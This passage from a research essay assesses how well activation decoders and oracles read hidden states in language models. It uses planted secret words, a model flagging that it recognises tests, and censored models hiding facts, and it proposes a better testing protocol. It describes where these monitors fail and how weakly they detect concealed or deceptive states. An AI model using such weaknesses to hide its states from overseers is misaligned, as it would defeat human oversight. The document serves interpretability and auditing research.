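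However, the symbol tracks only one kind of recognition. It appeared where the original model tends to remark that something looks like a test question, but in only 5 per cent of answers on a benchmark of harmful requests, where the original model more often remarks that someone may be testing its safety.

Donnelly and colleagues asked an activation oracle, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" and compared the strength of the two answers. The oracle was trained only on the original model, so its training could not have taught it what the symbol meant. It read activations from before the model wrote the symbol, and did best just before the model began to reason. The table gives the median AUROC over four sets of prompts for the best version of each method, where 0.5 is chance.

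| Method | Median AUROC |
|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | 0.717 |
| Probe | 0.661 |
| Activation oracle | 0.632 |
| Same question, without the oracle's training | 0.580 |

The oracle's score is biased upward because the researchers chose the best of 18 ways to read its answers using the same four sets they scored it on. It reached 0.72 on one set of reasoning problems, but the prompt's opening word alone predicted the symbol in that set with an AUROC of 0.973. It scored 0.56 on real conversations and was indistinguishable from chance on one of the two sets designed to study test awareness.

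These scores are far below the 94 per cent for cooperative Taboo models, even allowing for the different units. The test lacks two advantages that planted states often have, since the state varies between prompts and no single secret word names it. Donnelly and colleagues still consider it an easy setting in several respects, because the model relies on conspicuous cues. The low scores may have other causes. Just before the reasoning begins, the model may not yet have recognised the test, which would leave the oracle nothing to find. The model may also have learned to add the symbol to anything formatted like an exam question, without forming a belief about who is asking. Donnelly and colleagues tested only one organism and did not try an NLA on it.

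### Knowledge that developers taught a model to suppress

Censored models have hidden knowledge that no researcher planted but that can still be checked against known facts. For *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 questions on subjects that Chinese developers train their models to avoid, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, and collected more than 1,500 facts that the answers should include. Qwen3 models often refuse, evade or state falsehoods on these subjects, but they sometimes answer correctly, so they must have the knowledge.

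They built the set because a planted behaviour may be easy to detect for reasons unrelated to the method under test, or may differ from whatever produces false answers in real products. They confirmed that the knowledge was present. In one 8-billion-parameter model, ten ordinary answers per question contained 26 per cent of the facts. After the model was fine-tuned on general examples of honesty, none about the censored subjects, its answers contained 73 per cent.

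Casademunt and colleagues did not test an activation decoder on these questions. They tested prompting, fine-tuning, steering and probes, and looked briefly at a sparse autoencoder, but most of its features just reflected the words in the text. They found that showing the censored model its own answer, presented as another model's, detected false answers nearly as well as asking an uncensored model. So the best available natural test of hidden knowledge has no results for activation decoders, the methods this comparison most needs.

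*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use* tested oracles on three censored topics, and the results show why a score would be hard to interpret. The oracle for Qwen3 is itself a fine-tuned Qwen3, so it was trained on text about the same events. On some questions it disclosed more when it received no activations, perhaps because its fine-tuning had weakened the censorship. If it says that the model is hiding something about Tiananmen, it may be using its own knowledge rather than the activations.

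Decoders don't work well on a different model's activations, so it is hard to solve this problem by building the decoder from a model that lacks the knowledge. When Li and colleagues trained a decoder based on Ministral, a model from another company, to read Llama's activations, it scored between 0 and 20 per cent on their six kinds of fact, while the decoder based on Llama scored between 41 and 84 per cent. An easier check, which the oracle study recommends for all future evaluations, is to ask the oracle every question a second time without activations and count only what the activations add.

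### What survives of each claim

In the earlier formula, planting a secret usually lowers t, because neither the text nor the decoder's own knowledge supplies the answer. It also tends to raise r, the chance that the decoder reads the state, as long as the model is using the secret at the time and the decoder comes from a model that doesn't share it. Planted states are then easier to read but harder to guess, so a natural state can score higher even though the decoder reads it less well.

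Refusal training is the main exception, since it lowers both quantities. The oracle's score of zero on refusing Taboo models is therefore not evidence that it would fail on a conclusion the model had just drawn and was relying on. For the same reason, its 94 per cent on cooperative models is little evidence that it would detect a suspicion that surfaces in only some conversations.

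## When does a test score carry over to ordinary use?

A decoder's test score is an average over the states in the test. If some kinds of state are easier to read than others, the score depends partly on how many of each kind the researchers included.

### A score is a weighted average

Divide states into kinds, such as strong, medium and weak. Let wₖ be the share of kind k among the states that a decoder reads, and aₖ its accuracy on that kind. Its overall accuracy is then

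A = Σ wₖ · aₖ

where Σ means the sum over all kinds. The table works through an example with invented numbers.

| Kind of state | Accuracy | Share in the test | Share in ordinary use | Points added to test score | Points added to accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90% | 80% | 5% | 72.0 | 4.5 |
| Medium | 50% | 15% | 25% | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| Weak | 15% | 5% | 70% | 0.8 | 10.5 |
| All | | 100% | 100% | about 80 | about 28 |

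The decoder is the same in both settings, and only the mix of states differs. The gap between the two results is

A(test) − A(use) = Σ (wₖ(test) − wₖ(use)) · aₖ

The shares add up to 1 in each setting, so the differences in shares between settings add up to 0. The gap is therefore zero if the shares match or if accuracy is the same on every kind. Otherwise, it is zero only if a gain on one kind happens to offset a loss on another.

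Researchers choose the shares in a planted test, but nobody has measured the shares in ordinary use. Without those measurements, the formula can only place accuracy in use between the decoder's lowest and highest accuracy on any one kind, which in the example is between 15 and 90 per cent.

Even these limits hold only if planted and natural states of the same kind are equally easy to read. Sorting states by strength alone doesn't guarantee this. A planted secret and an equally strong natural suspicion may differ in how many tokens they cover or whether a single word names them.

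### Severe cases and healthy controls

Doctors have long had a similar problem with diagnostic tests. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, wrote that many tests had proved worthless after a promising start, partly because the studies had included too narrow a range of sick and healthy people. Researchers now call this spectrum bias, or the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, give the example of a pregnancy test tried out at an antenatal clinic. Most people there are either clearly pregnant or clearly not, so the test would look better than in the wider community, where some women are in the first weeks of pregnancy.

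Blood tests for Lyme disease show the effect in real data. *The diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for Lyme borreliosis in Europe* (Leeflang, Ang and colleagues, 2016) combined the results of 75 articles. The tests detected about 50 per cent of patients with the early rash, 77 per cent of those whose nervous system was infected, and 97 per cent of those with a skin condition typical of late disease. The tests look for antibodies, which a recently infected person may not have produced yet. The detection rate would therefore be much higher in a study of mostly late cases than in a clinic that sees mostly rashes.

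The measured rate of false alarms also depends on which people without the disease are tested. About 5 per cent of uninfected people tested positive in studies that used healthy controls, compared with about 20 per cent in studies of patients whom doctors already suspected of having Lyme disease. The corresponding mistake with decoders is to measure false alarms only on text unrelated to the planted state.

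The size of the effect is uncertain. *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2006) compared the diagnostic odds ratios of 487 studies. This ratio is the odds of a positive result in sick people divided by the odds in healthy people. It was 4.9 times as high in studies that used severe cases and healthy controls, but the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3, so the data are consistent with no effect. Unrepresentative patients can also make a test look worse. Studies that selected patients because a doctor had referred them for the test had about half the usual ratio. Taboo models that have learned to refuse can make a test look worse in a similar way.

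An inflated score does the most harm when a decoder reports nothing. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a probability p that a model holds a worrying state. If the decoder reports such a state with probability s when it is present and with probability f when it is absent, then the probability that the state is present despite a clean report is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

If p is 10 per cent and f is 5 per cent, a clean report lowers the probability to about 2 per cent when s is the test score of 80 per cent, but only to about 8 per cent when s is the 28 per cent from ordinary use. An investigator who relied on the test score would think the report had removed most of the risk, when it had removed very little.

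Ransohoff and Feinstein also warned against letting knowledge of the diagnosis influence how someone interprets the test. Among decoder tests, Bazzani and Mossing's Taboo test avoids this better than their injection test. The judge in the Taboo test has to guess the word, while the judge in the injection test is given the concept, which makes it easier to give credit for a vague description.

Usher-Smith and colleagues recommend developing and evaluating a test on data from the population in which doctors will use it. Researchers can only partly follow this advice with decoders, because few natural states come with a known answer.

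### Level, ranking, or whether a decoder works at all

Predicting the level of accuracy in ordinary use is the most demanding application of a planted test, and current evidence doesn't support it. The shares in ordinary use are unknown, and Szablewski and colleagues found that the training recipe alone can change a quirk's readability about fourfold.

Predicting which of two decoders will do better in ordinary use takes less information than predicting how accurate each will be. If one decoder is more accurate on every kind of state, it will be more accurate overall, whatever the share of each kind. If each is better on some kinds, the ranking can reverse between the test and ordinary use. Suppose a second decoder has accuracies of 80, 60 and 40 per cent on the strong, medium and weak states in the table. It scores 75 per cent on the test, below the first decoder's 80, but 47 per cent in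 ordinary use, above the first decoder's 28.

The evidence is mixed on whether planted and natural tests rank decoders the same way. Planted and natural scores rose together early in the training of Bazzani and Mossing's NLAs, but some later diverged. Planted tests may also disagree with each other. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites work by Anurin in which reinforcement learning improved reconstruction, but how well the explanations surfaced implanted behaviours fell or fluctuated, which Bazzani and Mossing's planted scores did not. A planted test can probably separate a poor decoder from a decent one, but it is a weak guide to choosing between two good ones.

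Planted tests are best at showing that a decoder can work at all. If a decoder names a secret word much more often than chance, and the word appears nowhere in the text, then the decoder can read some states of at least one kind. This result doesn't extend to kinds of state the test leaves out, because the decoder's accuracy on them doesn't affect its score.

### How much a score varies among secret words

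Accuracy varies widely even within one narrow kind of planted state. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested oracles for four models on the same 20 secret words. For each word they used 100 prompts and three wordings of the question to the oracle, giving 6,000 trials per oracle. The oracle received activations from the last ten tokens of the prompt but none of its text. It then either answered freely or chose among the 20 words according to the probability it assigned to each.

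| Model | Free answer | Choice among 20 words | Easiest word | Hardest word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | moon, 83% | rock, 12% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | jump, 63% | song and wave, 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | cloud, 59% | song, 5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | blue, 50% | leaf, 5% |

The single-word figures come from a slightly different method, which takes the most common of twenty free answers. On Qwen3-8B, the five easiest words average 67 per cent and the five hardest average 16 per cent. A researcher who happened to pick only the easy words would report about four times the accuracy of one who picked only the hard ones, with the same oracle and the same type of secret. A word's difficulty also depends on the model. "Rock" is the hardest word for Qwen3-8B and the second easiest for Gemma-3-27B.

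Choosing from a list helps because the oracle often has some information that doesn't appear in its free answer. Nearly all the wrong free answers named none of the 20 words; the oracle wrote "secret", "password" or "yes", or nothing at all. In those cases, scoring the candidates still found the right word 32 to 48 per cent of the time. Torrielli and colleagues explain that generic words compete with the secret for probability, and a fixed list removes the competition. But an investigator looking for an unsuspected state has no such list, so the lower scores for free answers are the better guide there.

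The choice of layer matters even more. For Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy was 6 per cent with activations from halfway through the network and 41 per cent with activations from three quarters of the way through. In Gemma-2-9B, the secret was readable mainly between a quarter and half of the way through. For three of the four models, the team used whichever of the oracle's three training layers scored best on this same task, which favours the oracle somewhat. Investigators can't do this for a natural state unless they have cases where they know the answer. Accuracy also varies from sample to sample. The same layer of Qwen3.6-27B gave 35 per cent on 100 trials and 23 per cent on the full 6,000.

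A reliable measure of confidence would help an investigator decide which answers to believe. Asking the oracle for a number from 0 to 100 did not provide one. Gemma-2-9B's oracle gave "100" on essentially every trial, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle's number was higher on average when its answer was wrong. Sampling twenty answers and using the share that agreed as the confidence worked better. For a Qwen3.6-27B model hiding "blue", the oracle reported 100 per cent confidence in both a correct and an incorrect answer, but agreement was 75 per cent for the correct answer and 10 per cent for the incorrect one. Across the four oracles, correct answers had higher agreement than incorrect ones in 72 to 89 per cent of pairs. With a list of candidates, at least 90 per cent of the most confident half of the answers were correct.

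Torrielli and colleagues adjusted these confidence scores to match actual accuracy on ten of the secret words, then tested the adjustment on the other ten. For Qwen3-8B, a standard two-number correction raised the average gap between confidence and accuracy on the new words from 6 to 9 percentage points. When they split the trials at random, so that every word appeared in both halves, the same correction reduced the gap from about 7 points to 2. For Qwen3.6-27B, the correction did carry over to new words, reducing the gap from about 15 points to 1. So a measure of reliability may fail to transfer even between secret words, which differ from each other much less than they differ from natural states.

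### Easy and hard wrong answers

A test can also be easy because its wrong answers are obviously wrong. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* shows how much this matters for an NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. For each of 40 real conversations, the experiment compared the NLA's description of one activation, treated as the true account, with other accounts. The NLA's reconstructor turned each account back into an activation, and the test picked the account whose reconstruction was closest in direction to the real activation.

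The true account beat descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It won only 60.2 per cent of comparisons against descriptions in which another model had made a single claim false, for instance by changing "trademark" to "copyright". The 60.2 per cent figure comes from 35 conversations and has a standard error of 6.7 points, so the 95 per cent interval runs from 47 to 73 per cent, which includes chance.

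The geometry explains the drop. The reconstruction from the true account already misses the real activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one token moves the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. By Pythagoras, which is accurate enough for angles this small, the new error is

√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees

which agrees with the average increase of 0.06 degrees that the experiment measured for false accounts. Swapping in the description of a different conversation added almost 24 degrees. Lightly rewording the true account without changing its meaning added 1.78 degrees, so a false account in the original words scored better than a true one in new words.

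The experiment assumes that the NLA's original description is true, although such descriptions contain many false claims. When the original claim is false, both accounts are wrong, and there is no reason for the "true" one to win. The comparison also uses the reconstructor rather than a person, so it mainly measures how little the training reward depends on any single claim. All the claims are about the conversation itself, and the experiment didn't include a reader who saw only the text.

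*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues for the same distinction on philosophical grounds. A description can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does in the model. Many planted tests mainly check whether a description can pick out the activation. A decoder that writes "moon" rather than "salt" has picked the right secret from very different options. An auditor often has to choose between much more similar descriptions, such as "the model is planning to deceive the user" and "the model is considering whether the user is being deceptive".

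### A protocol for tests that carry over

A better test would report accuracy separately for each kind of state, so that anyone who can estimate how often each kind occurs in ordinary use could calculate the weighted average. It would test injected concepts at strengths of α = 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05. At 0.05, the vector makes up only about a quarter of one per cent of the activation's squared length. The range should extend down to the strengths that the same concept has in ordinary text. Researchers should also use a probe to check that the vector is still detectable at the layer the decoder reads, because if it isn't, a miss may not be the decoder's fault.

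The concepts should include phrases, abstract ideas and relations as well as common nouns. A test might use twenty single words, twenty phrases such as "event horizon", and twenty states that need a sentence, such as "the manager deceived the user". Gong and colleagues have a useful check for phrases, in which they keep the list of candidates fixed, swap in a different activation, and see whether the ranking changes to match. If the ranking stays the same, it came from the candidates rather than the activation.

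Researchers who train secrets into models should plant the same secret using several recipes, such as distillation and the six that Szablewski and colleagues applied to finished models. The spread in results between recipes would give a rough idea of how much the results depend on the planting method. Researchers also need evidence that each model has the planted state at all. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites a study by Cooney and colleagues, who found that many models trained to lie do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say.

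Each correct description needs wrong alternatives that match its length, style and detail but differ in one claim. A test needs about 200 independent comparisons to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a true success rate of 60 per cent from guessing. Researchers should choose the layer, the prompts and any threshold on one set of concepts and report results on another.

Researchers should include a transcript-only baseline in the test and report how much the decoder adds to it. They can also design a test in which the transcript gives no clue to the answer, by pushing a model's activations in one of two directions while it processes the same transcript. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proposes this design and adds that researchers must confirm the induced state by other means, such as the model's later answers.

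To measure false alarms, researchers should run the decoder on the same texts with nothing planted. They should also test harder cases, where the text suggests a state the model isn't in, such as when it reads a story about a liar but has no intention to lie. If a decoder gives no false alarms in 100 trials, its true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. It takes about 300 trials without a false alarm to lower that limit to 1 per cent.

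Finally, the test needs natural states that researchers can check through the model's behaviour. For example, when Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, an analysis of its internal features suggested that it represented Texas on the way to answering "Austin". When researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This tested the analysis, because the model's answer could have contradicted it. A decoder could read the original activation, before the replacement, and a judge could score whether its description mentions Texas. Evidence outside the decoder can also settle part of the answer in other cases, such as Bazzani and Mossing's fabrication test and Claude's language switches, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced to training examples.

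Researchers could then measure the strength of these natural states and compare the decoder's accuracy on them with its accuracy on planted states of the same strength and type. If the two accuracies match, researchers can reasonably use planted accuracies in the weighted average. If the decoder does much worse on the natural states, strength and type don't capture everything that makes planted states easy to decode, and adjusting the shares won't correct the score.
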